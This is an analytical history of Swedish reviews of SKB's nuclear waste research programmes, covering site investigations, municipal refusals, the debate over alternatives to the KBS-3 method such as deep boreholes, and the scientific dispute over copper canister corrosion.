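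SKB therefore chose sites on other grounds. It proposed to drill at Forsmark and Simpevarp, which already had nuclear plants, harbours and, in SKB's judgement, good prospects of local support. It chose an area north of Tierp, inland from Forsmark, as a third site to add a different kind of geology. For Fjällveden in Nyköping, it planned only to make a new safety assessment from existing data and study transport and local support.

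The investigations would take place in two phases. In the first, lasting up to two years, SKB would find the best part of each area and check whether the favourable judgement from the feasibility study still held. If it did, about four years of fuller investigation would follow. SKB described the measurements in a separate report, whose stated purpose was to meet the government's demand for a clear programme.

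SKI sent the supplement to 60 consultation bodies and received 45 replies. SKI and SSI also introduced public hearings, held in three regions in February 2001, at which residents questioned SKB and the authorities. In *The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate's Review Statement* (2001), dated 13 June, SKI found the account of the choice of method considerably better than in 1998 and the material sufficient to start site investigations. It also found that SKB had not explained well enough how the geology at Tierp differed from that at the other sites, and should have tried to compare the known geological conditions more systematically. SKI wanted a new safety assessment after the first phase of drilling.

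The government gave its go-ahead on 1 November 2001 and had no objection to any of the three areas. The municipal council in Östhammar agreed on 4 December 2001 and the one in Oskarshamn on 11 March 2002, but the municipalities of Tierp and Nyköping declined. Tierp's refusal made SKI's doubts about the site there irrelevant and left SKB with two site investigations, the minimum that the government had set in 1995.

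Most of this passes the test. SKB responded to the conditions one by one, and this affected its field work. In its investigation programme for Simpevarp, SKB cited the integrated evaluation as the basis for where it proposed to investigate.

It is hard to decide what SKB had already planned. The 1997 paper described material that SKB meant to compile before it chose sites, so SKB already intended to produce an account of this kind. But the paper based those plans partly on the government's decision on the 1995 programme, in which the government had said that municipalities should see a collected account before site investigations began. A request from one review had become part of SKB's plan by the next, so applying the test to one three-year cycle at a time will understate the effect of a request that reviewers repeat. The formal checkpoint, at which the government ruled on the supplement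 before drilling started, is easier to credit to the reviewers of the 1998 programme.

Both supplements took time from the regular cycle.

| Step | After the 1992 programme | After the 1998 programme |
|---|---|---|
| The government orders a supplement | 16 December 1993 | 24 January 2000 |
| SKB delivers it | August 1994 | 13 December 2000 |
| The government rules on it | 18 May 1995 | 1 November 2001 |
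| SKB's next regular programme | September 1995 | September 2001 |

SKB had four months between the ruling and its next programme in 1995, but in 2001 it finished the next programme before the government had ruled. SKB wrote in *FUD-program 2001* (2001) that it had concentrated on research and technology because the supplement was so recent. This may help explain why SKI and SSI found that programme's planning unclear.

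### A study that SKB delivered without changing course

In its decision on the 1995 programme, the government also pointed to the need for a study of the advantages and drawbacks of placing the repository in northern or southern Sweden, and on the coast or inland. SKB published one in November 1998 and concluded that general comparisons gave no reason to prefer north or south, or coast or inland, and that only studies of particular areas could show whether they were suitable. SKB had reached a similar conclusion in 1994, that local conditions mattered more than the part of the country.

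Comparing coastal and inland sites matters because of groundwater. Rainwater tends to sink into the rock in higher areas inland (recharge) and rise again in low-lying areas, often near the coast (discharge). Groundwater might therefore take a longer path from the waste to the surface if the repository is in a recharge area. In the 1994 supplement, SKB itself had listed pronounced discharge areas among the conditions to avoid early in the search.

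SKI still considered the question open after the study. In 2001 it noted that SKB had chosen to give little weight to regional recharge and discharge, and told SKB to develop a better basis for that judgement. SKI also advised SKB not to rule out Hultsfred, an inland municipality west of Oskarshamn, before investigating recharge, discharge and the depth to salty groundwater there. SKB had no plans for a site investigation in Hultsfred, and in 2002 it began drilling only at its two coastal sites.

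SKB may have been right about the geology. The government had asked only for a study, and an honest study can find no general difference. But the request did not steer SKB, which did the study, cited it in the next programme, and kept to its earlier conclusion and plans. The government could have made SKI's advice on Hultsfred a condition before the site investigations began, but it let SKB proceed with the sites the company had proposed.

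### Did municipal refusals or the coming licence application drive the changes?

SKB met resistance to drilling long before the government ordered any supplement. Local people guarded the hill of Kynnefjäll in western Sweden around the clock for about twenty years from 1980, and SKB could not start drilling there. In the autumn of 1985, demonstrators at Almunge, east of Uppsala, stopped a test drilling before it reached ten metres. Johansson writes that this contributed to a pause in the search for a site, and that later siting work was based on safe rock and voluntary participation.

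The dates support only part of this account. Four years after Almunge, SKB still planned to pick three sites and then inform the municipalities. It turned openly to volunteers in 1992. By then the government had asked for more openness, and new legislation required an environmental impact statement and consultation with the people affected. Municipalities also had a veto under the Natural Resources Act, although the government could override it in some circumstances. The Council, then known as KASAM, described the veto as important to municipalities that were considering a feasibility study. Almunge, the new law and the review of the 1989 programme all gave SKB reason to seek volunteers, but the record does not show how much each contributed to the change. The order of December 1993 came too late to have caused it.

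Municipal refusals best explain where SKB drilled. SKB held discussions with about twenty municipalities and carried out feasibility studies in eight. It also wanted to do one in Varberg, home of the Ringhals plant, but the municipality refused. After the votes in Storuman, Malå, Tierp and Nyköping, the only places left from SKB's proposal were the two with nuclear power plants. No reviewer had asked for that outcome, and SKI had wanted to keep an inland alternative open.

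SKB would have had to write much of this anyway for its coming application, because the environmental impact statement had to cover alternative sites and methods, as well as the consequences of not building. In 2000 SKB expected to apply between 2006 and 2008, so the government's conditions brought the work forward by at least five years.

The municipalities also took part in the government review, however. They commented on each programme as consultation bodies, and the government decided in 1996 that they should see SKB's full account before site investigations started. Under the rules on financing nuclear waste, they could receive up to 2 million kronor a year for their part in the process, and in 2001 SKI supported their request for more. Environmental organisations had no such funding, although several had asked for it. A municipality could use the review to demand answers from SKB,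 and SKB had to take the demands seriously because the municipality could leave the process.

SKB also wanted the checkpoint. In the preface to the supplement of December 2000, it asked the authorities and the government to say whether it could keep to KBS-3 and go ahead with the sites it had chosen. Such a statement would help it when it asked local councils for permission to drill. During the review of the 1998 programme, the People's Campaign against Nuclear Power and Nuclear Weapons had objected that such a statement would be a premature approval. SKI answered that support for KBS-3 at this point was one stage in a continuing evaluation, not final approval.

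## The requirement of comprehensive research and the alternatives to KBS-3

SKI could treat its support for KBS-3 as provisional only as long as somebody was studying other methods. Sections 11 and 12 of the Nuclear Activities Act require SKB to carry out comprehensive research (*allsidig*, literally "all-sided"). On a wide reading, SKB must study other methods as well as its own, while on a narrow reading it must study only the questions that matter for the safety of the method it has chosen.

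### What "comprehensive" means

The Act does not define "comprehensive", but its original structure is a good clue to what the legislature wanted. In 1984 section 6 required a research programme before a new reactor could load fuel, and section 12 required another every three years, but only the three-yearly programme had to be comprehensive.

The industry took this difference seriously. In 1984 SKB, then called SKBF, published *Kärnbränslecykelns slutsteg*, a programme for Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3 that dealt mainly with KBS-3. SKBF explained that a comprehensive programme would have to evaluate different methods and solutions, and that this could wait until 1986. It therefore postponed questions about reprocessing, canister and buffer materials other than copper and bentonite, and other repository designs, including deep boreholes.

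This is strong evidence for the wide reading, because it comes from the company that would have to do the extra work. SKBF did have something to gain, since assigning the alternatives to section 12 kept them out of the licensing case. But the purpose of the Act also supports the wide reading, since the legislature wanted research to continue after the reactors had started. According to Löfgren and Andersson, when the government let the two reactors load fuel in June 1984, it accepted KBS-3 but wanted more experience and better technology before a final decision on the method. Research on KBS-3 alone would have given the government little basis for that decision.

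SKI and the government still interpreted the requirement broadly in the early 1990s. In its review of the 1992 programme, SKI wrote that comprehensive research meant following up and studying alternative methods, and the government also linked comprehensive research to alternatives in its decision of December 1993. SKB would have to cover alternatives in its environmental impact statement, which gave it a second reason to study them.

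The narrow reading has some support in the wording. Section 11 covers the research companies need to fulfil their duties, and a company with a licensed method can argue that it no longer needs research on another. SSM now comes close to this position. It found the 2025 programme comprehensive, although SKB discussed no other disposal concept in it, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (KVA) noted in its *Yttrande om Fud-program 2025* (2025). This shift came from the licensing of KBS-3. Parliament has not changed the word "comprehensive", and even the amending act of 18 June 2026 in Svensk författningssamling leaves sections 11 and 12 as they were.

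The Council took a position between the two readings. In its final report, which it published under its Swedish name as Kärnavfallsrådet (2022), it wrote that SKB must report and carry out all research that matters for long-term safety. It also restated five criteria from 2017, under which a comprehensive programme should:

- describe the planned research clearly and give reasons for it
- explain why SKB has chosen a particular method
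- make clear what results SKB has achieved and relate them to research by other organisations in Sweden and abroad
- give reasons for the choice of research partners and describe how the cooperation works
- show the size of the different research programmes through budgets and timetables

The Council added that a programme should include already licensed facilities, cover the whole chain from interim storage to disposal, and connect research on the rock with research on the engineered barriers.

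None of the criteria requires SKB to develop an alternative to KBS-3. The requirement that SKB explain its chosen method comes closest, if "method" means a method of disposal, because SKB can hardly defend KBS-3 against alternatives it knows little about. Budgets would have been just as useful to critics, because they would have shown how much SKB spent on each line of research.

The Council proposed that an independent body, rather than SKB, should follow alternative methods abroad and report on them. It wrote that this was needed because the industry was focused on its chosen method. The Council had done some of this work itself, but it closed at the end of the month in which it made the proposal.

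### Deep boreholes in the reviews

A deep borehole repository would consist of holes drilled several kilometres into the bedrock. The operator would lower canisters into the bottom part of each hole and seal the part above. Groundwater at that depth is usually very salty and therefore heavier than the water above it, so the two hardly mix. If a canister leaked, the radioactive substances would therefore probably stay deep underground. The method relies mainly on the rock, whereas KBS-3 relies more on the canister and the clay. Its weaknesses are largely practical. Nobody can go down to check a canister or a seal, a canister could get stuck on the way down, and it would be hard to bring one back up.

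In the 1986 programme, SKB briefly reviewed the ideas being discussed internationally. They included burying the waste beneath the deep seabed or an ice sheet, launching it into space, and transmutation, which uses nuclear reactions to turn long-lived substances into shorter-lived ones. SKB concluded that only disposal deep in the rock on land was feasible for Sweden in the foreseeable future, and SKI agreed. Within that category, SKB planned to study deep boreholes, horizontal placement of the canisters, and WP-Cave, a repository nearer the surface with a "hydraulic cage" to keep groundwater out. In comments compiled by SKB, one reviewer found the programme less over-optimistic than the earlier KBS reports but thought that SKB had still left out some alternatives.

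By 1989 SKB had looked at both WP-Cave and deep boreholes. It judged that WP-Cave would cost more than KBS-3 and that its safety was more uncertain. It stopped work on WP-Cave, against the advice of the National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel and the Council. It lacked the material to compare deep boreholes with KBS-3 and planned to continue studying them.

In its December 1990 reply, the government told SKB to keep following alternative methods and not to commit itself to any one method before the questions of safety and radiation protection were solved. But it also found deep boreholes and an idea for long tunnels under the Baltic less suitable. Löfgren and Andersson conclude that the government had in practice dropped both. About a year earlier, SKB had said that nobody could yet make the comparison for boreholes.

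SKB nevertheless included boreholes in a larger comparison for the 1992 programme, together with WP-Cave and two tunnel designs. KBS-3 came out best, and SKB said it now knew enough to give one system priority. SKI replied that to rule out an alternative, SKB had to show either that it was less suitable than KBS-3 or that finding out would take resources out of proportion to the expected benefit. SKI did not think SKB had studied the alternatives in enough detail to make a well-founded choice, at least of the detailed design, but accepted that SKB should spend most of its effort on a KBS-3-type method. The government asked SKB to assess again, in the 1995 programme, what was known about the alternatives.

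According to SKI, SSI proposed during the review of that programme to end the Fud review in its existing form, because a review of the 1998 programme would conflict with the examination of applications. SSI thought reviewers could still examine some things in the old way, including SKB's long-term research on alternatives to KBS-3. The proposal could have given the alternatives a more prominent place, but the reviews continued with KBS-3 at the centre.

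According to Riksdagen, the government called boreholes less suitable and nine years later asked SKB to describe, in the supplement to the 1998 programme, the research needed to compare them with KBS-3. The answer mattered for SKI's test because a long and expensive research programme would itself be a reason not to start one. SKB did not have to carry out the research.

When the government licensed the repository in January 2022, it held that no alternative method existing "today" could be the best one. The anti-nuclear group Milkas (2025) quotes part of this statement in its comments on the 2025 programme.

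Little of this passes the test for steering. SKB had named deep boreholes as a subject for the comprehensive programme in February 1984, before anyone had reviewed a Fud programme, so the Act itself probably had more influence than the reviews. The reviewers obtained accounts and comparisons from SKB but never got it to develop a second method. They also could not stop it from abandoning WP-Cave.

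### The argument that review entrenched KBS-3

The history of deep boreholes supports a more general objection, that the reviews helped to lock in a method they should have kept open. The argument has four premises:

1. SKB spent its research money mainly on one method.
2. Knowledge of the other methods therefore stayed thin.
3. The lack of knowledge then became a reason to keep the chosen method.
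4. Each time the state accepted a programme, it made the choice harder to reverse.

Söderberg's history of KBS-3, written for SKB, describes how large resources went early into developing one method for spent fuel. KVA counts more than 1,000 reports and articles from fifty years of research, and more than 100 doctoral projects that SKB and its predecessor partly funded. In the 2025 programme, the two sections on corrosion and material properties of the canister alone cite 42 works published since 2022. These figures do not show how much SKB spent on alternatives, but nothing comparable exists for deep boreholes.

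But this concentration began before the reviews, which can at most have allowed it to grow. The industry had developed KBS-3 to get its last reactors started, so by the first regular programme in 1986 the method already had a head start and a government decision behind it.

SKB admitted in 1989 that there was a gap in its knowledge of the alternatives, and SKI complained about the gap after the 1992 programme. SKI also found in 1979 that nobody had sufficiently investigated the advantages and drawbacks of different repository depths. It made the same point in 1984 and returned to the subject in its comments on the 1986 programme and again on the 1989 programme, when it stressed depths greater than those SKB had studied. Löfgren and Andersson describe this as a constantly recurring comment.

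SKB had a partial answer to this from the start. SKBF pointed out that a very large part of the research would be useful for any repository design, as long as the fuel was going into Swedish bedrock. This is plausible for research on, for example, how fuel dissolves in groundwater, but less convincing for deep boreholes, where the rock, the water and the drilling differ from anything SKB would encounter at 500 metres.

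The third premise is the most damaging if true, and SKI's test shows how it could be true. Every year of work on KBS-3 increased the research a rival needed to catch up. The expected benefit of studying a rival also fell as KBS-3 came closer to a licence. An alternative could therefore become easier to reject with each programme, even if nobody had learned anything new about it. The government's 2022 statement has the same weakness, because a method that nobody has developed will not be available today, whatever its merits.

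However, SKB dropped one alternative, WP-Cave, after a study and for reasons of safety and cost that reviewers could examine. The third premise fits deep boreholes much better than WP-Cave.

SKB also drew on a 1984 decision in which the government found KBS-3 acceptable. Löfgren and Andersson stress that this decision neither approved the method for construction nor excluded others. In 1986 SKB cited the decision as its reason for making KBS-3 the reference for all its studies. By 1989 SKB was describing it as an approval, and as confirmation that a method existed that met society's safety requirements.

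The reviewers told SKB in 1990 and again in 1993 not to bind itself to one method. The government had no legal power to attach conditions to a programme until the 1992 programme. After that, it could have required SKB to do field research on a second method or pay someone else to do it. Instead, it asked SKB to report what it knew, which SKB could do without redirecting much money.

The reviews probably made KBS-3 harder to displace, because reviewers let SKB's lead grow while accepting that lead as a reason to continue. This does not mean that deep boreholes or any other method would have been safer, and a fair comparison might well have ended with KBS-3.

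### The case for concentrating on one method

In its defence, SKI argued that it was unreasonable to run extensive technical development of several methods in parallel for a long time, and that the programme would have to narrow step by step. It also held that the generation that had used the electricity was responsible for developing a solution and showing that it was safe. SKI did not consider leaving the choice open for later generations a reason to delay, because they would be able to choose differently anyway.

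SKBF had argued more generally in 1984 that if Sweden insisted on the greatest possible safety, it would never start building, because someone could always add another safeguard or wait for better science. SKBF said society should instead decide how safe a repository has to be, as it does for other dangerous activities.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether KBS-3 has to be the best method or only safe enough. SKB can show that a repository is safe enough by studying KBS-3 thoroughly, and it has no great need to know how boreholes would perform. But if KBS-3 has to be the best method, somebody has to know the others well enough to rank them. The government spoke of the best method when it granted the licence, so it cannot rely entirely on SKBF's argument.

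Concentrating on one method also has scientific advantages. According to KVA, SKB has always followed the principle that researchers must analyse each new problem until they fully understand it. Doing this for one combination of copper, clay and rock has taken half a century. If SKB had spread the same money over three or four methods, it might have understood none of them well enough to get a licence.

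SKB also did not fix the design when it chose the method. In 1986 it wrote that choosing a canister material would largely tie it to one form of disposal and should not happen earlier than necessary. SKI asked it to investigate titanium and stainless steel as well as copper. SKB later rejected titanium, and by 1992 it preferred a copper shell around a supporting steel canister to the earlier idea of a copper canister filled with lead. SKI then warned it not to fix the canister design, the depth or the type of rock too soon. Even the repository that the government licensed in 2022 is a reference design, which Kärnavfallsrådet called partly theoretical. By then SKB had found that it would have to weld the base of the canister as well as the lid.

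SKB did not have the power to keep every option open. In 1983 parliament decided that Sweden would dispose of its spent fuel without reprocessing it, except for fuel it had already sent abroad. SKI still wanted SKB to consider reprocessed waste in its research after 1986, but the company could not plan its repository around a policy that parliament had rejected.

These are good reasons for SKB to have developed only one method, but weaker reasons for leaving SKB to judge the others. A small independent group could have followed research on deep boreholes for decades at a fraction of the cost of developing them, and told the government when its understanding of the method was out of date. The Council proposed roughly this in 2022, after the choice had been made.

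### The comments on the 2025 programme

SSM still asks for views on alternative methods, and the replies it received in 2025 show that the disagreement over what "comprehensive" means has continued since the licence was granted.

KVA praised the programme as well structured and detailed, and found the planned research logical and well justified. It observed that SKB mentioned no strategy other than final disposal, but did not count this as a fault, because other strategies would conflict with current political decisions and lie outside SKB's assignment. It still thought SKB could discuss some of them as part of following developments abroad.

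KVA also asked whether Sweden might have to rethink the disposal concept, wholly or in part. It mentioned new reactor types, new fuels, reprocessing and transmutation. It estimated that transmutation could shorten the isolation period for the waste from about 100,000 years to far less than 1,000. KVA did not suggest returning to deep boreholes. Its alternatives would change the waste before disposal, and SKB could not adopt them without a new national policy.

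The Sundsvall branch of the People's Campaign against Nuclear Power and Nuclear Weapons made much the same observation but drew a harsher conclusion. According to SSM's summary, the group argues that the programme does not fulfil its legal purpose, because SKB treats KBS-3 as the final choice and studies details within it. The group wants SKB to test whether the method itself is safe in the long term, and says that a Fud programme should identify gaps in knowledge, not consolidate the choice of method. This view is close to the original, wide reading of the Act.

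Milkas wants SKB to abandon KBS-3. It thinks boreholes at least three kilometres deep have not been studied enough, and it mentions the geologist Nils-Axel Mörner's DRD method as another alternative. But most of its reply is about the dangers of radiation and the weaknesses it sees in the copper, clay and rock of KBS-3. It does not compare the methods, so it adds little to the case for boreholes. Although Milkas wants KBS-3 abandoned, it also asks for a full-scale trial with real fuel, which would require more research on that method.

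Other organisations were content with the programme's direction. Miljövänner för Kärnkraft, a group that supports nuclear power, called it realistic and well thought out within the limits of current law. The municipalities of Oskarshamn and Kävlinge had no objections, though Oskarshamn had not examined the science or the technology.

KVA and the Sundsvall group therefore agree on what SKB left out but disagree on whether SKB had to include it. SSM sided with KVA when it found the programme comprehensive. The question is now unlikely to affect what SKB builds for spent fuel from the existing reactors, but the licence covers only that fuel. The Council warned that new reactors could produce waste with different properties and require one or more new repositories, each with its own licensing process. The choice of method would then be open again, and the state would know little more about deep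 boreholes than it has learned from the existing programme.

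## Copper corrosion: review in a scientific dispute

Because SKB developed only one disposal method, the safety of the repository depends heavily on how long copper lasts. SKB expects the canisters to contain the fuel completely for more than a million years, which, as SSM points out, places high demands on the copper and on SKB's knowledge of it. Researchers at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, have argued since 1986, when the Fud programme began, that copper can corrode even in water without oxygen, and no review has ended the dispute.

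### What attacks a copper canister

The copper shell is 5 centimetres thick. The industry chose copper in 1978 partly because it believed copper was immune to corrosion in pure, oxygen-free water, according to *Evolution of hydrogen by copper in ultrapure water without dissolved oxygen* (2011), a report on SSM-funded experiments.

Both sides agree that air trapped in the clay will first turn some of the copper into oxide, until the copper, microbes and other materials have used up the oxygen, which should take 200 years at most. The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste's *Minutes of the discussion workshop on Mechanisms of Copper Corrosion* (2010) give an expected corrosion depth of 30 micrometres before the clay is saturated with water. If the copper reacted with all the available oxygen and corroded evenly, the depth would be 300 micrometres, or 0.6 per cent of the wall's thickness.

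After that, the main threat is sulphide, which is naturally present in groundwater and also comes from minerals in the clay and from bacteria that convert sulphate. It reacts with copper to form copper sulphide, even without oxygen. How much copper is lost depends mainly on how much sulphide gets through the clay to the canister, so the clay has to keep protecting the copper for as long as the fuel needs to be contained.

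The original dispute concerns a third reaction, in which copper takes oxygen from the water molecules themselves and releases hydrogen. This reaction stops when the hydrogen around the metal reaches a certain pressure. According to standard data, this pressure is about 10⁻¹⁶ bar at room temperature, so corrosion should stop almost at once. The KTH researchers measured about 10⁻³ bar in warmer water. If they are right, corrosion could continue as long as hydrogen escapes through the clay and rock.

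Corrosion would have to remove an average of 50 nanometres a year to get through 5 centimetres of copper in a million years. A canister could fail sooner if corrosion concentrated in pits or cracks.

### Experiments in oxygen-free water

Gunnar Hultquist of KTH reported the reaction in 1986, but moisture had disturbed his hydrogen probe. Szakálos, Hultquist and Wikmark (2007), in *Corrosion of Copper by Water*, acknowledged this and presented new measurements. They put thin copper foil in a glass vessel of deionised water inside a steel chamber. A palladium membrane, which only hydrogen can pass through, separated this chamber from a second one with a pressure gauge. The copper first used up the remaining oxygen. Hydrogen then appeared, and at 73 °C its pressure levelled off at about one thousandth of a bar. The foil gained 1.5 milligrams, but the oxygen gas in the vessel could account for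 only about 0.8 milligrams of this. A control run without copper produced no hydrogen.

In a second experiment, at room temperature, they pumped the hydrogen away continuously for 11,000 hours. They put the corrosion rate at less than a micrometre a year. Their final hydrogen reading corresponds to about 0.2 micrometres a year if one copper atom oxidised for each hydrogen atom produced.

These experiments show that hydrogen formed in a vessel containing copper. They are weaker evidence about the copper itself, because X-ray analysis found only ordinary oxides and the researchers had to propose an unknown product containing hydrogen. Christina Lilja of SKB pointed out that different studies reported hydrogen rates that varied by a factor of 3,000 under nominally identical conditions.

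The SSM-funded experiments followed the same design. *Evolution of hydrogen by copper in ultrapure water without dissolved oxygen* reports hydrogen in the tests with copper but none in a test with platinum, and calls corrosion the most obvious explanation. The platinum test makes it less likely that the steel chamber produced the hydrogen. However, leaks forced the researchers to cut the programme considerably, so they ran only three tests.

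A repeat of the experiment at the Finnish research centre VTT also produced hydrogen, but the results suggested that most of it did not come from corroding copper. *Copper corrosion experiments under anoxic conditions* reports that the amount of hydrogen implied a copper oxide layer 200 nanometres thick, while the measured layer was only 6 nanometres. Corroding steel may have produced the hydrogen in at least one of the vessels.

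SKB commissioned the most thorough repeat from Uppsala University. Boman, Ottosson and colleagues (2014), in *Corrosion of copper in ultrapure water*, kept 99.9999 per cent pure copper at 50 °C in a nitrogen-filled glove box. They measured hydrogen in three vessels, two without copper, and the pressure initially rose in much the same way in all three. They opened other vessels after one, three and six months to look for corrosion products on the copper, in the water and on the glass. They found no copper oxide on the metal with their most sensitive method, and concluded that the corrosion rate was probably below 1 nanometre a year.

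The stronger evidence from Uppsala is the clean copper surface, because the hydrogen measurements could not have settled the matter. In a follow-up, *Copper in ultrapure water*, Ottosson, Boman and colleagues (2015) explained that hydrogen had leaked out through the edge of the membrane. The steel also gave off about 100 times as much hydrogen as the copper could have produced at the highest corrosion rate consistent with the chemical analyses. The researchers rebuilt the equipment, baked one steel vessel in a vacuum at 440 °C for three weeks, and extended the exposures to 29 months.

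At a public meeting in 2009, Peter Szakálos said that canisters might collapse within 1,000 years, according to Kärnavfallsrådet's newsletter *Fler bitar krävs i korrosionspusslet* (2009). This is the most alarming figure in the dispute, and it did not come from these experiments. The table shows what each figure would mean if corrosion were even and constant.

| Basis | Corrosion per year | Time to get through 5 cm |
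|---|---|---|
| Boman and colleagues, pure copper at 50 °C | below 1 nanometre | over 50 million years |
| Rate that would consume the wall in the assessment period | 50 nanometres | 1 million years |
| Szakálos and colleagues, hydrogen pumped away at about 20 °C | about 200 nanometres | somewhat over 200,000 years |
| Szakálos's warning in 2009 | 50,000 nanometres | 1,000 years |

Corrosion would have to be more than 200 times faster than in the room-temperature experiment for the wall to disappear in 1,000 years. The international experts who discussed the KTH results in 2009 found that many of the corrosion rates in the group's predictions came from water containing oxygen. Hydrogen could also make copper brittle, and a canister could then break before it corroded through. The experts saw no evidence for this but wanted a systematic study.

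Even the slower KTH rate would matter over a million years, so SKB cannot dismiss the experiments because the 1,000-year claim is weak. But the rate applies to pure water with hydrogen constantly removed. SKB argues that compacted clay would hold the hydrogen back and slow the reaction, and that sulphide would do more damage than water.

### Copper from the Äspö laboratory

SKB has also buried copper in clay and rock at Äspö, where conditions are closer to those in a repository than conditions in a glass beaker are. Its long-term buffer test, LOT, was designed mainly to study the clay but also contained copper. SKB wanted to compare the copper's average corrosion rate in the early period with a prediction of less than 7 micrometres a year. In another test, MiniCan, SKB placed small model canisters in the rock at about 15 °C, mainly to find out what happens to the iron insert after the copper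 shell leaks.

Retrieved copper shows how much metal has corroded, but not when. At 7 micrometres a year, corrosion would get through the canister wall in about 7,000 years, but if trapped oxygen caused the corrosion, it would stop once the oxygen was gone. The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste's *Mechanisms of Copper Corrosion in Aqueous Environments* (2009) reports that field tests often left copper(II) compounds on the metal, a sign that oxygen had been present. This fits SKB's explanation that trapped oxygen was the cause, but it does not exclude a slower reaction after the oxygen ran out.

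The LOT test became a separate dispute. In February 2020, three environmental organisations, Naturskyddsföreningen, JV and MKG (2020), gave up discussing it with SSM and turned to the government. They said SSM was repeating an outdated picture of copper corrosion and had accepted the industry's safety assessment in 2016 despite strong objections from its own corrosion expert.

In March 2026, SKB was still drawing up a plan for analysing copper from Äspö, including samples from LOT, MiniCan and the prototype repository. SSM wants the results from all these tests and a summary of what SKB has learned from them. SSM expects the results to help check predictions for the first period after closure, but they cannot check a forecast for a million years.

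### How the Council's meetings led to a new experiment

For about twenty years after Hultquist's article, SKB gave reviewers little new research on the subject. Eriksen (1989) concluded from an early repeat of the experiment that the reaction was thermodynamically impossible. Allan Hedin of SKB said in 2009 that interest had declined after attempts to repeat Hultquist's work failed. Szakálos replied that SKB had done only one such experiment in 23 years and had let oxygen into it. SKI commissioned another test in the early 1990s. Nobody followed it up, although Hultquist said that the one part done according to his instructions had shown corrosion.

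At the same meeting Willis Forsling, a chemist on the Council, agreed that SKI and the Council should have pressed SKB for more research much earlier. Seven regular Fud programmes had given them the opportunity between 1989 and 2007, but the question was revived only when the new KTH paper appeared in 2007. SSM then commissioned *A Review of Evidence for Corrosion of Copper by water* (2009), which examined the group's methods and theory.

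The Council held its meeting in Stockholm on 16 November 2009, before almost 300 people. KTH, SKB, SSM and the Council chose a panel of four foreign experts in chemistry and materials science, and an American corrosion researcher moderated. The panel discussed whether copper could corrode without oxygen, and what further information would confirm the process and show its importance for the repository. Afterwards, each expert wrote a statement, and the Council published the statements with edited transcripts.

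Under this format, neither side could easily dismiss the panel as the other's choice, and both had to answer questions in public. But data were missing, and none of the experts could say whether the KTH researchers were right. The experts wanted a series of experiments, each designed to answer part of the question. Gaik Khuan Chuah, a chemist from Singapore, criticised SKB's plan for more literature studies and suggested that SKB and the KTH group do the experiments together.

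Two of the experts met again at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in November 2010, with a consultant and two people from the Council. Nobody from KTH or SKB attended. According to the Council's minutes, the panel thought the reaction might occur in extremely pure water but should not shorten the life of the canisters, and it recommended that an outside laboratory copy the KTH method and apparatus as closely as possible. By then, SKB had included an independent repeat of the experiment in its 2010 programme.

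This comes close to steering. Before the request, SKB had been planning to review literature, and the Uppsala work that came after it lasted for years. But the request came from a Council meeting, not a government condition, and SKB had other reasons to act. It was about to apply for a licence and had already been working on the question for two years.

The experiment SKB got differed somewhat from the one the panel had recommended. Boman and colleagues state that their study reproduced neither the KTH conditions nor those in a repository. The KTH researchers had used 99.95 per cent pure copper and ground it with abrasive paper. The Uppsala group used purer copper, polished it electrically and heated it in hydrogen to remove the oxide. These differences made the experiment a better test of whether pure copper reacts with pure water, but less useful for explaining why the KTH group had found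 hydrogen.

The difference became a new point of dispute between the two sides. One suggestion was that hydrogen left in the metal had made the Uppsala copper less reactive, and another was that its surface was too smooth. Ottosson and colleagues found no support in the literature for the first idea and tested the second by scratching some of the copper.

SSM's own workshop in August 2013 found no clear evidence of an effect that mattered for safety, according to its *Workshop on general corrosion of copper* (2014). SSM also published *Corrosion of copper in distilled water without molecular oxygen* (2013), on tests that lasted up to 19,000 hours. The researchers could examine the copper only after exposing it to air, which might have altered the surface. SSM wrote that nobody understood why the measured hydrogen pressures differed from those predicted by theory. The argument continued in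 the journals. Hultquist, Graham and colleagues again reported hydrogen in *Corrosion of copper in distilled water without O2* (2015), and Hedin, Johansson and Werme replied with *A further comment* (2016) on their results.

### The court's questions and the government's answer

The dispute had the most influence when SKB needed a licence. In August 2017, before the main hearing in the Land and Environment Court, Szakalos, Rosengren and colleagues (2017) submitted a statement that several research groups, including one at the University of Florida, had confirmed corrosion at a rate that was not negligible. In January 2018, the court advised the government that the repository was permissible only if SKB showed that it would meet the Environmental Code in the long term despite uncertainty about five processes. SSM (2018) lists them:

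- corrosion by oxygen-free water
- pitting caused by sulphide
- stress corrosion caused by sulphide, in which metal under tension cracks
- hydrogen embrittlement
- the influence of radiation on pitting, stress corrosion and embrittlement

For the two sulphide processes, the court included the "sauna effect", in which heat from the fuel evaporates water and leaves salts behind.

On the same day, SSM recommended approval and left the details to the stepwise review. It judged that SKB had the potential to meet the safety requirements, according to SKB's *Swedish Radiation Safety Authority recommends approval of the Spent Fuel Repository*.

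SSM and the court also treated the canister differently. In a reply to critics, SSM (2018) rejected a proposal to require a specific level of corrosion resistance, because nobody could verify it the way SSM can verify a manufacturing requirement. SSM sets overall levels of protection and lets SKB derive the detailed requirements. Under this approach, uncertainty about copper matters only as far as it could make the repository as a whole unsafe.

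In February 2018 the environment ministry asked SSM to compile the comments it had received on the five processes and explain how it had dealt with them. KVA says years of criticism led to an extensive programme of corrosion research, which began in 2019. SKB supplied its additional material on the canister the same year. The timing suggests that the court's opinion was a major reason for the programme, perhaps more so than any Fud review, since SKB could not build without a permit.

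In March 2021, a KTH team led by Jinshan Pan published a study of the risks of hydrogen embrittlement and stress corrosion. It found that these risks were considerable, according to *KTH-forskare avvisar SKB-kritik av viktig kopparstudie* by MKG, which reviews nuclear waste questions for environmental organisations. Christofer Leygraf, an emeritus professor at KTH, told the government that the study confirmed the court's fears. SSM and the Council received it for comment that autumn.

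Two SKB employees and a consultant published their criticism of Pan's study in February 2022, so the exchange in the journal began only after the government had granted the licence. In its review of that year's Fud programme, Kärnavfallsrådet (2022) quotes the government's reasoning that the stepwise review and the Fud research would together ensure that SKB took future results into account. The government thus relied on later reviews to deal with questions that earlier ones had left open.

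### What reviewers asked for after the licence

In its last review, in December 2022, the Council asked for research on how copper takes up and transports hydrogen and on whether SKB's limits for stress corrosion hold under gamma radiation. It also asked for a validated model of how copper slowly deforms under load. In its review of the 2019 programme, SSM had called for experiments on canister materials with the right chemical composition, exposed to strong radiation, water and heat together. In the next review, it proposed a study of radiation and sulphide corrosion acting on copper at the same time.

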